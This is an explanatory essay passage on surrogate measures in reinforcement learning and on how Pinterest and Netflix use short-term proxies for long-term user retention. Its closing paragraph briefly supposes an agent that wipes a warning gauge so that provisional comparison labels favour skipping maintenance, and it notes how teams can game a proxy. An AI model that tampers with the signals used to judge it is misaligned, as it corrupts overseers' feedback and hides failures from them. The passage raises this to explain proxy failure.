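Six quarters of data were enough for a good prediction, while extrapolating the effect so far would have given nearly twice the true figure. With one quarter, the index was badly wrong, yet its standard error was only 0.3 points. The standard error does not measure whether surrogacy holds. Nobody could have known that six quarters would be enough without the nine years of data.

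### The last frame of a clip as a surrogate

A clip's last state plays the same part as the gauge. The bootstrapped return adds a forecast V(sₙ) to the rewards in the clip, and the forecast depends only on that state. For it to be right about both opening clips, the future must not depend on the decision at step 0 once the last state is known:

$$P(\text{future} \mid s_n, a_0) = P(\text{future} \mid s_n)$$

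This is surrogacy, with the last state as the early measure and the decision as the treatment. It is also the requirement that the state contain everything that affects what happens next. If the last frame shows the gauge, the forecasts are 0 and −10, and servicing scores 9 higher. If it shows only a running machine, both clips get the same forecast, and servicing scores 1 lower because of its cost.

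The forecast also depends on what people do after the clip. Suppose the owners in the older records called a mechanic, who charged 1, whenever the gauge reached 5. In those records, a reading of 5 is followed by a loss of only 1. An agent that relies on them will rate servicing now and skipping the same, although the neglected machine will break if no one calls a mechanic.

*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) raises a related problem in its report on a workshop where 26 experts, most of them from online platforms, discussed how to predict long-term effects from short experiments. A permanent change to a service keeps affecting people after the early measurements end, which breaks the surrogacy assumption. Similarly, the last state can summarise one past decision but not a policy that goes on neglecting machines.

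### Retention at Pinterest and Netflix

Operators of recommendation systems face this problem on a large scale. They want people to keep coming back for months, but return visits are a rare and noisy signal that can't be attributed to any single recommendation.

*Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest, a site for finding and saving images, chose its proxies. A candidate had to correlate with later return, be visible during a session or soon after it, and still predict return after the researchers accounted for related signals. They looked at which behaviours came before a lasting rise from at most one active day a week to at least three.

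The model was only moderately good at predicting who would become more active. It ranked a person who did above one who didn't 65–70% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Clicks and brief looks at many topics turned out to be bad signs once the researchers adjusted for how many images each person saw and compared people with their own recent habits, though they had seemed good before. Saving images and exploring topics in depth remained good signs.

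Pinterest used these findings to define rewards for deeper sessions and interest in new topics, and a penalty for images that people open and close almost at once. In online tests lasting three to four weeks, the reward for deeper sessions raised the number of sessions with a meaningful action by 0.36% and weekly active users by 0.1%.

The researchers at first penalized any view shorter than one second, and overall results on the home page improved. Longer measurement showed that less active users were coming back less, which the early average had hidden. A view of half a second to a second was often the start of real interest for these users, more so than for others. After the team halved the threshold for them, activity rose among both less active and more active users.

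*GenRec* (Li, Houthooft and colleagues, 2026) adapts a language model to rank Netflix's whole catalogue. Separate reward models, fitted to past data, estimate how strongly each kind of viewing is associated with users later returning, exploring more widely and continuing to use the service. These estimates serve as proxies for long-term outcomes, and examples that score higher get more weight in training. The researchers chose this method over reinforcement learning, which did better in preliminary tests but required many more resources to train.

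In a four-week test on about 10% of Netflix's traffic, the new ranker improved the company's main measure by 0.006%, a statistically significant gain. The test compared the whole new ranker with the old one, so it doesn't show how much the proxies contributed.

Four weeks may be too short to reveal that a proxy eventually backfires. Sigerson and colleagues describe a Facebook experiment that removed some ranking penalties, including one on clickbait, for a random group of users. The group was more active than other users after a month but less active after two years. The experts thought such reversals were rare, and in 200 Netflix experiments the decision after two weeks matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. But platforms usually stop experiments that look bad early, so there is less evidence about changes that start badly. The experts also warned against gaming a proxy.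 If people who are active on day 7 tend to be active on day 60, a team can send everyone a notification on day 7 and improve the proxy without improving anything else.

Both companies learn from logged behaviour, such as plays and saves, and don't ask anyone to compare two options. Logs record how people responded to what the system selected for them, but not which of two recommendations they would prefer in hindsight. Engineers who do collect comparisons could still use a proxy to label pairs provisionally and replace each label when the outcome arrives. In the machine example, the gauge reading would lead them to label servicing as the better choice at step 4, and the breakdown at step 20 would confirm that label. If the agent had wiped the gauge, they would provisionally label skipping as better, and the agent would train on that label for sixteen steps.
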